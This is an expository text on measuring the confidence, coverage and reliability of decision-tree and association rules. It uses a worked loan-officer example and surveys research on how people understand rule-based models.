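The base rate is the share of a class among all cases. The officer refused 80 of 200 applicants, so the base rate of refusal is 40% and that of approval is 60%. Lift is the confidence of a rule divided by the base rate of its conclusion:

lift = (a/n) / (base rate)

The refusal rule has a lift of 0.90/0.40 = 2.25, so applicants with debts and a low income are 2.25 times as likely to be refused as applicants in general.

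| Rule | Coverage | Confidence | Support | Base rate | Lift | Share of class captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and low income: refuse | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 40% | 2.25 | 56% |
| Debts and income not low: approve | 20% | 60% | 12% | 60% | 1.00 | 20% |
| No debts: approve | 55% | 83% | 45.5% | 60% | 1.38 | 76% |

The middle rule has a confidence of 60% and a lift of exactly 1, so knowing that an applicant has debts and an income that is not low predicts approval no better than knowing nothing about the applicant. But the officer approved only 29 of the 90 applicants with debts, or 32%, so applicants with debts whose income is not low were approved at nearly twice the rate for all applicants with debts. Lift therefore depends on which group supplies the base rate, and the user has to decide which group makes the right comparison.

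A rule can have high confidence and a lift below 1. Oracle's *Apriori*, which calls lift "improvement", gives an example in which the two sides of a rule have frequencies of 40% and 90% and occur together 30% of the time. The lift is 0.30/(0.40 × 0.90), or 0.83. If the conclusion is the side with the 90% frequency, the rule's confidence is 75%, which is lower than the conclusion's overall frequency.

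Ranking rules by confidence can be misleading, as the weather tree on Togaware's page shows. One leaf covers 83% of the days and predicts no rain the next day with 86% confidence. Another covers 7% and predicts rain with 77% confidence. The printed shares imply that rain followed about 21% of all days, so the no-rain rule improves only slightly on the base rate of 79%, with a lift of about 1.1. The rain rule has lower confidence but is much more informative, with a lift of about 3.6.

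Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 2.5 for refusals and 1.67 for approvals, so lifts for different classes are hard to compare. Lift also does not measure how many cases a rule covers. A refusal rule that covers only one applicant has the maximum lift of 2.5 if that applicant was refused.

Two related measures help here. Leverage is support minus the support we would expect if the conditions and the conclusion were unrelated:

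leverage = a/N − (n/N × base rate)

For the refusal rule this is 0.225 − 0.10 = 0.125. In a random group of 50 applicants we would expect 20 refusals, and the rule has 45. The 25 extra refusals are 12.5% of the 200 cases. A rule that covers one refused applicant has a leverage of only 0.003. Conviction compares errors instead:

conviction = (1 − base rate) / (1 − confidence)

Conviction here is 0.60/0.10 = 6, because predicting "refuse" for a random applicant would be wrong six times as often as the rule is. Conviction is infinite for any rule without errors, however few cases the rule covers.

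In a paper summarised in SMU's *Research on Association Rule Mining*, researchers compared a grocery shop's sales with simulated sales that contained only random noise. They found that confidence depended systematically on how common a rule's conditions were, and that lift filtered out the noise poorly. They proposed two replacements, hyper-lift and hyper-confidence, which filtered out the noise significantly better than lift.

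### Confidence as an estimate

The 90% figure exactly describes the 50 applications in the record, but most people who read the rule want to know how often the officer would refuse such applicants if he kept deciding the same way. For that question, the 50 applications are a sample and 90% is only an estimate. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* describes confidence as an estimate of the conditional probability of the conclusion given the conditions.

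When software prints coverage, confidence and support only as percentages, they do not show how reliable the estimates are. A table of 40 applications in which 10 applicants have debts and low incomes, 9 of them refused, gives 25% coverage, 90% confidence and 22.5% support, the same as a larger table with the same proportions. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that support corresponds to statistical significance, but readers can use it that way only if they also know N, the number of applications in the table.

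The problem is easiest to see with a rule that covers very few cases. Suppose the record also held the day of each decision, and the officer had decided 5 of the 50 applications on a Friday and refused all 5. The rule "if debts, low income and decided on a Friday, then refuse" has a confidence of 100%, so by that measure it is better than the rule without the Friday condition.

If Fridays made no difference and the true refusal rate were 90% every day, five refusals out of five on Fridays would still occur with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

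We compare the Friday rule with the shorter rule because the shorter rule already contains the effect of debts and low income. Against the base rate of 40%, five refusals out of five would have a probability of only 0.4⁵, or 1%, and that effect would look like an effect of Friday.

There are several ways to correct a confidence for the number of cases behind it. The simplest is the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary case of each class:

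(a + 1) / (n + k)

where k is the number of classes. The refusal rule falls slightly, from 0.900 to 46/52 = 0.885. The Friday rule falls much further, from 1 to 6/7 = 0.857, so the two change places. In the arules package, as Hahsler, in *arules*, explains, the user can apply this kind of smoothing by setting smoothCounts to 1.

With two classes, the Laplace correction pulls every estimate towards one half. The m-estimate pulls it towards a rate p₀ that the user chooses, usually the base rate, and the user also chooses how strong the pull is:

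(a + m × p₀) / (n + m)

This is the same as adding m imaginary cases, a share p₀ of which belong to the class. With p₀ set to the base rate of 0.4 and m = 10, the refusal rule has an estimate of 49/60 = 0.817 and the Friday rule 9/15 = 0.600. The Laplace correction is the special case where m = k and p₀ = 1/k.

The choice of p₀ can decide which rule ranks higher. We know that these five applicants have debts and low incomes, so it would be reasonable to replace the base rate with 0.9, the confidence of the shorter rule. With m = 10, the Friday rule then gets 14/15 = 0.933. The correction shrinks the rule's apparent advantage but cannot reverse it for any value of m, because five refusals out of five are, if anything, weak evidence that the Friday rate is higher. That the ranking depends on p₀ suggests that five cases are too few to settle whether the Friday rate really is higher.

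An interval shows this uncertainty more directly. The method in many introductory courses takes the observed share p = a/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the Friday rule this gives an interval from 1 to 1, as if five cases had proved that the officer always refuses. The Wilson interval avoids the mistake. It contains every possible true rate for which the observed share would be less than 1.96 standard errors away, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of from the observed one. The ends of the interval are

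[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96 for 45 refusals out of 50, and from 0.57 to 1 for 5 out of 5, so the Friday rule could be much worse than the rule it is supposed to improve. When a rule has no errors, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), and the officer would need to refuse 35 out of 35 Friday applicants before it passed 0.9. At the rate of five in 200, this would take about 1,400 applications.

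The other two loan rules have intervals of 0.75 to 0.89 ("if no debts, then approve") and 0.45 to 0.74 ("if debts and income not low, then approve"). The second interval includes 0.5, so we can't be sure that the officer approves most applicants of this kind, and a different sample of 40 could have reversed the rule's conclusion.

C4.5's pessimistic error, which the program uses when it prunes trees and shortens rules, is the upper end of another interval. The program looks for the error rate at which it would have only a 25% chance of seeing as few errors as it did. For a rule with no errors in n cases, this rate is

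1 − 0.25^(1/n)

which is 24% for the five Friday cases. For 5 errors in 50, the pessimistic rate is about 14%. Subtracting these from 1 gives confidences of 0.76 and 0.86, so C4.5 would prefer the shorter rule. The setting of 25% is itself called the confidence factor in some versions of the software. It has nothing to do with the confidence factor that Agrawal and colleagues defined, and lowering it makes the program more pessimistic.

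| Measure | Debts and low income (45 of 50) | The same, on a Friday (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed confidence | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Laplace correction | 0.885 | 0.857 |
| m-estimate, p₀ = 0.4, m = 10 | 0.817 | 0.600 |
| 1 minus C4.5's pessimistic error | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Wilson 95% interval | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 1 |

### Why confidence is too high on the training data

All these corrections assume that somebody chose the rule before counting the cases. A tree-learning program instead counts the cases for many possible splits and keeps the splits with the best counts. A split may have the best counts because the feature matters or because of luck, and usually both contribute. Luck in the training data does not carry over to new cases, so a rule's confidence tends to be lower on new cases than on the training data.

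The Friday rule shows that a program can find a perfect-looking rule by chance after little searching. An irrelevant condition that picks out five applicants has a 59% chance of picking only refusals. If the program tries three such conditions, each picking out a different five applicants, the chance that at least one picks only refusals is 93%.

The effect also occurs in larger groups. If an officer decides by tossing a coin and a program examines 100 separate groups of 20 applicants, the chance of 15 or more refusals in any one group is about 2%, but the chance that at least one group has that many is 88%. The program would then report a rule with a confidence of 75% or more, even though the officer refuses people at random. A 95% Wilson interval for 15 refusals out of 20 runs from 0.53 to 0.89, which excludes the true rate of 0.5, so the user would not see the problem. Such an interval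 is designed for a rule picked without looking at the results, and this rule is the best of 100.

The number of possible rules grows quickly in real data. If the loan record held income as a sum of money, 200 different incomes would give the program 199 possible cut-offs. In a shop with 10,000 products, there are about 500 billion possible rules with two products as conditions and one as the conclusion. Even if no product had any connection with any other, about 25 billion of these rules would pass a test at the 5% level. Kliegr and colleagues say in their 2018 review that chance rules with deceptively high confidence are a well-known problem, and that this is why programs print support next to confidence. A minimum leaf size removes the chance rules that cover the fewest cases, but larger ones can remain, as the example of the coin-tossing officer shows.

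The usual way to allow for the search is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of rules the program tried. For 1,000 rules, it raises the threshold for the chi-square statistic from 3.8 to about 16. The refusal rule's statistic is 69, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it even after a long search. The actual search was very short, because the program had only two yes-or-no features to choose from. We can therefore conclude that debts and low income go with refusal in this officer's decisions, but not that the true refusal rate is 90% rather than, say, 82%.

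### Measuring confidence on other cases

The obvious remedy is to keep the rule unchanged and measure its confidence again on held-out data. Suppose the program grows the loan tree on 100 of the 200 applications, and 25 of these applicants have debts and low incomes. The officer refused 24 of them. The other half also includes 25 such applicants, of whom he refused 21. The rule's confidence is therefore 96% on the half used to grow the tree and 84% on the held-out half. The figure to report is 84%, with a Wilson interval of 65% to 94%.

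The drop from 96% to 84% could be due to chance, because there are only 25 cases in each half. But only the figure from the training half is biased upward.

Researchers can build this division into the tree itself by using one sample to choose the splits and a second to estimate the class shares in the leaves. Every class share then comes from cases that had no influence on the tree's shape. Statisticians sometimes call the result an honest tree. The interval for any single leaf contains the true class share about as often as its stated level implies, but the intervals for all the leaves may not hold jointly at that level.

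Both methods leave less data to work with. With half the applications, the program may miss a real split, and the interval for each rule is wider than it would be with all 200. In the loan example, the interval from the held-out half is about 0.28 wide, compared with 0.17 for all 50 cases. The narrower interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the effect of the search.

Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently and works well for measuring a tree's overall accuracy, but it is less useful for a single rule. Ten-fold cross-validation grows ten trees, and the rule may appear in only some of them, perhaps with a different cut-off for income. The average accuracy describes the procedure that produced the trees rather than the one rule, from one tree, that the user wants to know about.

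Held-out data also lose their value if the user keeps using them to select rules. If someone checks 100 rules on the held-out half and publishes the five with the highest confidence there, those five figures will again be too high. Measuring the excess would require a third set of cases.

### When many decisions come from one person

The formulas for intervals assume that cases are independent, but decisions by the same person often are not. An officer may follow a habit, copy what he did with the last similar file, or be strict for a week after a bad loan. Fifty such decisions contain less information than fifty independent ones, so an interval that ignores this will be too narrow.

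This officer's 50 decisions are relevant evidence about what he will do next month, with some allowance for good and bad weeks. For a question about how loan officers in general decide, however, the sample contains only one officer. A Wilson interval of 0.79 to 0.96 does not measure how his colleagues differ from him, and another 5,000 of his decisions would not show this either.

With several officers, we can estimate the loss. Suppose the 50 decisions came from five officers, with ten each. Survey statisticians divide the number of cases by the design effect, which is

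1 + (c − 1) × r

where c is the number of cases per person and r measures how alike one person's cases are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone's to 1 for identical. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 50 decisions are worth about 18 independent ones. The interval for a confidence of 90% widens to between 0.68 and 0.97. Even this is a rough guide, because nobody can estimate r well from five people.

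The same dependence can make a held-out test misleading. If the program puts some of an officer's decisions in the training data and the rest in the held-out data, it can learn his personal habits and score higher on the test because of them. The user has to hold out all the decisions of some officers to find out whether a rule applies to other officers. Holding out the most recent weeks is a better way to test whether the rule will still apply next month.

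### Certainty, probability and confidence

In everyday English, confidence is a feeling, but a rule's confidence is calculated from the officer's recorded decisions, which don't show how sure he was. The rule would have a confidence of 90% whether he felt sure about nearly every refusal or hesitated over all 45. He might also have been completely certain about each of the five exceptions he approved, perhaps because he knew of a guarantor whom the table does not mention. To learn how certain he felt, we would have to ask him, preferably before he knew how the loan turned out.

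A rule's confidence is different from the probability that a trained model often gives with each output. Suppose a scoring model estimates a 55% probability of default for every applicant with debts and a low income, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. The rule "if debts and low income, then refuse" then has a confidence of 100%, because the bank refuses every applicant who meets its conditions. We can check this confidence by counting refusals. The 55% is an estimate of how likely these applicants are to default, so checking it means following the loans to see whether about 55% of such borrowers default, which statisticians call testing the model's calibration.

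For a single decision tree, the two numbers can be the same. Software usually reports a tree's probabilities for a new applicant as the share of each class among the training cases in the applicant's leaf. An unpruned tree with a separate leaf for the five Friday cases would therefore give the next applicant in that leaf a 100% probability of refusal.

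## The trade-off between confidence and coverage

The leaf for Friday decisions has 100% confidence but covers only five of the 200 applications. Rules with very high confidence often cover few cases, and simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern.

Adding a condition to a rule can never raise its coverage, but its confidence can rise or fall. Suppose a new condition splits the n cases that a rule covers into groups of n₁ and n₂ cases, in which the conclusion holds with confidences c₁ and c₂. The rule's own confidence is the average of the two, weighted by size:

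c = (n₁/n) × c₁ + (n₂/n) × c₂

The rule "if debts, then refuse" covers 90 applicants and holds for 61. Splitting them by income gives

61/90 = (50/90) × 0.90 + (40/90) × 0.40

The whole rule's confidence is a weighted average of the groups' confidences, so at least one group has a confidence as high as the rule's, and if the groups differ, one is higher. A program can therefore produce a more confident rule by keeping only the group with the higher confidence. It can repeat this until all the remaining cases have the same label or no feature separates them.

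| Rule | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 100% | 40% |
| Debts: refuse | 45% | 68% |
| Debts and low income: refuse | 25% | 90% |
| Debts, low income and Friday: refuse | 2.5% | 100% |

The difference between the groups can arise by chance. Suppose the program divides the 50 applicants with debts and low incomes at random into two groups of 25. Because the number of refusals, 45, is odd, one group must have at least 23 of them, which is a confidence of at least 92%. About one time in three, that group has 24 or 25. Restricting the rule to the better group halves its coverage and raises its confidence from 90% to between 92% and 100%, even though the feature that separates the groups has no bearing on the decision.

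Some rules are worse than others on both coverage and confidence. "If low income, then refuse" has a coverage of 40% and a confidence of 67.5%, both slightly lower than those of the rule about debts. The rules that no other rule beats on both measures form a Pareto frontier. With debts and income as the only features, the first three rules in the table make up the frontier for refusals. To choose among them, the user has to decide how much coverage to give up for more confidence.

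### Leaf size, depth and thresholds

In most software, users make this trade-off indirectly, through the settings. The minimum leaf size sets the lowest coverage a rule can have. With 200 cases and a minimum of 20 per leaf, every rule covers at least 10% of the cases.

The minimum applies to both sides of a split, so a rule can be lost even when it covers enough cases. If the minimum is 45, the program cannot separate the 50 applicants with debts and low incomes from the other 40 with debts, because 40 cases are too few for a leaf. The tree stops at "if debts, then refuse", and the rule for the 50 applicants, which has 90% confidence, disappears.

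A depth limit of d allows at most d conditions per rule and at most 2^d leaves. The average leaf therefore covers at least 1/2^d of the cases, but a single leaf can cover far fewer. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, measured the effect of depth on trees trained to reproduce other models' outputs. On a credit-risk dataset, a tree of depth 6 agreed with a neural network on 94% of cases and had 101 nodes, which means 51 rules. At depth 14, agreement reached 100% with 163 rules. The six-point gain in agreement therefore reduced the average coverage of a rule from 2% to 0.6%. They do not report using held-out cases, so some of that gain may be overfitting.

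Programs that search for association rules ask for a minimum confidence and a minimum support, and return every rule that passes both. Kliegr and colleagues warn that there may be millions of such rules even for small datasets. On the loan table, with minimums of 80% for confidence and 20% for support, three rules pass:

- if debts and low income, then refuse
- if no debts, then approve
- if no debts and income not low, then approve.

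Raising the minimum support to 25% removes the refusal rule, whose support is 22.5%. The broader rule "if debts, then refuse" has enough support but too little confidence. The program therefore returns only approval rules, so a reader learns nothing about why the officer refuses anyone.

### A charge for each leaf

Pruning adds a penalty for each extra rule. Recent papers on optimal trees usually write this penalty as λ instead of α, and look for the tree that minimizes the error rate plus λ times the number of leaves. The table gives this total for three values of λ.

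| Tree | Errors in 200 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf: approve | 80 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Debts only | 48 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Debts, then income | 40 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

As in pruning, the income split is worth keeping only if the penalty is below 0.04. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), which presents a fast search for near-optimal trees, uses penalties of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 in its tests, all of which would keep the split. With a penalty of 0.005 on the News dataset, the new program found the best tree in under three minutes, while STreeD, an exact search program, took more than twenty hours.

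Multiplying λ by the total number of cases gives the minimum number of errors a leaf must prevent to be included in the tree. At λ = 0.02, the minimum is 4 errors for 200 applications and 2,000 for 100,000. A leaf cannot prevent more errors than it has cases, so with 100,000 applications, a practice that affects 1,500 applicants could not get its own leaf, even if a rule described the practice perfectly.

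The penalty added by each leaf can vary. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) raises the number of leaves to a power θ before multiplying by λ. For classification trees, its best theoretical guarantees on error depend on this extra parameter. If θ were 0.5, for example, the third leaf would add only 0.32λ to the total, and the income split would stay in the tree until λ reached about 0.13.

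### Computing the whole frontier

Each value of λ gives one tree, but some trees on the frontier are not the best for any value. One example is the officer who refuses applicants with either debts or a low income but not both, with 50 applicants in each of the four combinations. The best trees with one, three and four leaves make 100, 50 and 0 errors. The four-leaf tree has the lowest total when λ is below 1/6, and the single leaf does when λ is above 1/6. The three-leaf tree never has the lowest total, so a user who wanted exactly three rules would not find it by adjusting λ.

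Several recent methods therefore compute the whole frontier and let the user choose. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) does this for pruning, where the trade-off is between the number of tests removed and the number of errors. The paper studies two ways to remove a test. Replacement turns a test and everything below it into a single leaf. Raising deletes a test and one of its branches, then moves the other branch up into its place. In the loan tree, replacing the income test with a leaf adds 8 errors, while deleting the debts test and raising the income test to the top adds 12.

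A program can find the best sequence of replacements quickly, but finding the best sequence of raising operations is NP-hard. Harviainen and colleagues still computed the complete frontier for standard benchmark data, and found that the usual pruning heuristics in ordinary software come close to it. Their frontier covers only the trees that pruning can produce from a given tree, so a different tree might do better.

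*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) grows its trees from scratch to summarise recourse, meaning the changes that would get a rejected person accepted. Its frontier sets the cost of these changes against their effectiveness, and the paper proves that a program can compute every tree on the frontier exactly for any maximum depth. In *MOSS*, Liu (2025) computes a frontier between accuracy and stability for small sets of rules. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) also looks for Pareto-efficient rule sets and limits their complexity, defined as the total number of conditions in all the rules.

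Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on coverage in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*. They argue that the best existing programs are designed mainly for accuracy and often do poorly on coverage or brevity. Their two algorithms guarantee a level of coverage by using the fact that a rule adds less new coverage when the set already contains many others. In their experiments, the algorithms' average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of the next best program, and their accuracy was also higher.

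### Rules that cover few cases make more errors

Narrow rules often look better than broad ones on the training data but do worse on new cases. Researchers call narrow rules small disjuncts because the rules for one class form a disjunction, a list joined by "or". *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) drew attention to the problem and defined a rule's size as the number of training cases it classifies correctly. By that definition, the loan refusal rule has a size of 45.

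The early studies used only one or two datasets each. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, used thirty and tested both C4.5 and Ripper, which learns rules directly. On a dataset of congressional votes, C4.5 without pruning produced about 50 leaves, 45 of them smaller than size ten. Leaves of size four or less accounted for 5% of the correct predictions on test cases but 73% of the errors.

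Weiss summarises the pattern in a number called error concentration. It is 1 if the smallest leaves make all the errors, 0 if the errors are spread in proportion to correct predictions, and −1 if the largest leaves make them all. For C4.5 without pruning, it averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.87. The loan tree scores 0.19 on its own training cases. Its smallest leaf makes 15% of the correct predictions and 40% of the errors.

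Luck in the search for good splits partly explains this, and it affects small groups most. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* adds that some small rules describe patterns that really are rare. Errors in the data, missing features and a shortage of training cases harm these rules more than the others.

Deleting the small rules is only a partial solution, because their cases move to larger leaves, which may misclassify them. In Weiss's tests, pruning lowered C4.5's average error only from 18.4% to 17.5%. He also tried using only the largest leaves and making no prediction for cases that fell outside them.

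| Training cases covered by the leaves used | Test error without pruning | Test error with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| 70% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 18.4% | 17.5% |

Pruning helped only when the leaves in use covered more than 80% of the training cases. At lower coverage, pruning made the results worse because the large leaves now included difficult cases from the small ones.

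The table also shows a second way to trade coverage for confidence. Adding conditions to a rule raises its confidence on the training data, but much of the gain may be luck. Leaving out the narrowest rules lowered the error on new cases in most of Weiss's datasets. On a dataset of liver patients, however, the largest unpruned leaves, covering 10% of the cases, had an error of 36.2%, slightly worse than the whole tree's 34.5%.

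### Anchors: fixing confidence first

Another approach is to set the confidence in advance and accept whatever coverage results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use it to explain single outputs of a trained model. To explain the output f(x) for an input x, their program generates variations z of the input and looks for a rule A that x meets and for which

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A) ≥ τ.

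They call this probability precision, which is the rule's confidence when the model's outputs are used as the labels. They set the precision threshold τ at 0.95 and, among the rules that meet it, prefer the one with the highest coverage.

We can use the loan tree as the model and the 200 applicants as the variations. Suppose we want to explain why the tree refuses an applicant with debts and a low income. The tree refuses 50 of the 80 applicants with low incomes, so the rule "low income" has a precision of 62.5% and a coverage of 40%. This rule would be enough if τ were 0.6. With τ at 0.95, the rule must include both debts and low income, which raises its precision to 100% and cuts its coverage to 25%.

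For a complex model, the program can only estimate precision by querying the model repeatedly. It requires 95% certainty that a rule's true precision is high enough. The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. Once it has found an anchor, it discards every candidate with lower coverage, since adding conditions cannot raise coverage. A rule that repeats every feature of the input always passes, so the search can always find an anchor, but that anchor may cover no other input.

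Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data about income, reoffending and loans, using three models on each dataset. Average precision on test cases ranged from 93% to almost 100%, while average coverage ranged from 1% to 29%. For one model of reoffending, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible between them covered about half.

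Coverage is lowest for rare classes and for inputs near the model's decision boundary. One model estimated a 57% chance that a man earned over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and country. A rule that long is precise, but readers mostly learn from it that the case was close.

### What thresholds hide

A minimum support threshold can exclude every rule that predicts a rare class, because a rule's support cannot exceed the base rate of its conclusion. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a minimum support of 2% excludes every rule that predicts fraud, however reliable.

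Small groups can be merged before the program learns any rules. Charlton, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction*, learned rule lists from the records of 1,018 patients. They combined every tumour type with fewer than ten patients into a "Rare Tumour" category, then split it into benign and malignant. About 6% of the patients were in these two groups. Merging was sensible, because even if all nine patients with a tumour type had the same outcome, the margin of error would be wide. But any survival rate for "rare tumours" is an average over different diseases and may describe none of them well.

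Exceptions are easy to lose too, and they can be the most useful part of an explanation. Suppose the loan table also recorded guarantors, and that among applicants with debts and low incomes, only the five whom the officer approved had one. A minimum leaf size of ten would remove this exception. The rule "if debts and low income, then refuse" would still be right 90% of the time, but a refused applicant who wanted to know what she could change would not learn that the approved applicants in her group all had guarantors.

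Lowering the threshold would bring back this rule, along with many that reflect only chance. When someone already suspects a particular exception, it is better to test it directly. Suppose an auditor asks in advance whether the officer treats applicants from one small village differently, and finds that he refused all three applicants from there who had no debts. He usually refuses 17% of applicants without debts, so three refusals out of three would happen by chance about once in 200 times. Three cases are still very few, but the result would justify a closer look at the files. The same three refusals would be much weaker evidence if a program had found them after checking hundreds of villages.

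### A few broad rules and a stated remainder

Full coverage can also hide the lack of a clear practice in some cases. The loan tree has a rule for every applicant, including "if debts and income not low, then approve", which holds for only 24 of the 40 it covers and might have come out the other way in another sample. We could instead report that the officer refuses most applicants with debts and a low income (45 of 50), approves most applicants without debts (91 of 110), and has no clear practice for the other 40. These two rules cover 80% of the applications and are right for 85% of those they cover. Adding the third rule raises coverage to 100% but lowers overall accuracy to 80%.

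Some evidence suggests that people use partial rules well. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of the cases, all of them correct. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, which gives each feature a weight, made predictions for 89% of the cases and were right for 68% of those. A second anchor raised coverage to 62% but lowered precision to 87%. On the reoffending data, both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation, so the advantage was not consistent.

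A partial account is misleading unless it states how many people it leaves out and describes who they are. Otherwise its author could improve the reported confidence by omitting decisions that the rules explain poorly. A default rule at the end of a rule list has the opposite problem, because it assigns a class to everyone the other rules don't cover, and the reader can't tell which people had too little evidence for a specific rule.

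The people in the remainder may also be the ones with the most reason to ask for an explanation. If the officer refused an applicant with debts and a reasonable income, she would learn from the partial account that he approved 24 people like her and refused 16. She would also learn that the two recorded features do not explain the difference, so someone would have to look at her file.

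## How people read rules and their numbers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can use a rule by asking students to predict a model's outputs from its anchors. A person can use a rule correctly without believing it, and can also believe a false rule. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

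A rule that is easy to apply may still be wrong. "If debts, low income and decided on a Friday, then refuse" is easy to apply, and some readers may find it believable, but five cases are too few to show that Fridays matter. A rule can also seem wrong and still fit its data. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recall a model trained on pneumonia patients that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. The link existed in the records because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so a doctor who relied on it to give them less care would put them in danger.

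### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues tested how well people can apply different kinds of rule sets. The rules recommended meals or medicines for invented aliens, so participants could not use what they already knew about food or drugs. Depending on the question, participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one feature of the alien would affect whether the suggested recommendation was correct.

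The rule sets varied in length, in how often they repeated the relevant features, and in the number of intermediate concepts. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that can be used in several rules. In the loan example, we could define "overstretched" as "has debts and a low income" and then write rules about overstretched applicants.

| Addition to the rule set | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
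|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a relevant feature | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Intermediate concepts had a clear effect for both medicines and meals. Length had a statistically significant effect for only one of the two, and repetition had no statistically significant effect for either. Researchers often try to make rules readable by reducing the overlap between them, but these results suggest that they should worry more about length and intermediate concepts.

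Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that named concepts should make complicated rule sets easier to follow. In their example, checking whether an odd number of five features is present takes 16 rules without such concepts and 8 with them. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether names help more when readers already know the concept or when the rules use it more often.

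Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Participants generally took longer to answer questions about changing a feature than to work out a recommendation, by 9 to 21 seconds on average, and they got more of them wrong. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision has to answer this harder kind of question.

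These figures come from people who were already fairly good at logic. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants online but kept only 367, mainly because the others did not answer all three practice questions correctly in either of two attempts. More than half of the recruits therefore had trouble applying the rules after a short tutorial.

How well people can use a tree seems to depend more on the length of the relevant path than on the size of the whole tree. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, ran a pilot survey with 18 students and teaching assistants, using trees with 3 to 10 leaves that sorted animals into classes. They rated trees with more leaves as harder to understand, with a correlation of 0.95. But their performance was more closely related to the depth of the deepest leaf they needed for an answer than to the number of leaves.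 Across four tasks, the correlations for this depth ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, while those between the number of leaves and the time taken ranged from 0.42 to 0.66.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) repeated the survey with 69 respondents and 98 questions and again found this depth to be the most important factor. An applicant without debts can read her decision from the loan tree after one test, and she would still need only one test if the tree had twenty more leaves for applicants with debts.

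The pilot also suggests that people find it harder to interpret the numbers in a tree than to follow its branches. Respondents classified 98% of the animals correctly. When asked which features would have to change to put an animal in a different class, they answered correctly 92% of the time. In the last task, they had to find a property unusual for a class, such as laying eggs among mammals, by comparing the number of animals at each point in the tree. Only 62.5% of these answers were correct. Some respondents had misunderstood the task, so unclear instructions may account for part of the difference.

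### Short rules and long rules

Programs are usually designed to produce short rules and small trees, partly to avoid overfitting. Many researchers also assume that people prefer them, but the evidence is mixed.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues studied business students who had no experience with decision tables, trees or rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were slower, less accurate and less sure of their answers with larger models, although size mattered less in some parts of the study. They did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid.

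In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students which of two models was easier to understand. The models came from three programs that learn trees and three that learn rules. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students preferred larger models for data about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. Piltaver and colleagues report only that larger models were generally harder to understand. The two accounts also differ on the number of students, which Fürnkranz and colleagues give as 100 and Piltaver and colleagues give as 50.

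The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Huysmans and colleagues measured how well people used a model, while Allahyari and Lavesson asked people for their opinions. A longer model takes more work to apply, but someone who knows the subject may find its extra detail reassuring. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred explanations that listed every feature and showed whether it counted for or against the diagnosis.

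Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the effect of length on plausibility. They made pairs of rules, usually one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases and mostly had similar confidence. Crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada judged which rule in a pair was more plausible, and by how much, for seven cents a judgment. The researchers chose topics intended to let people understand the rules without knowing whether they were true. Across five experiments, 390 participants made nearly 3,000 judgments.

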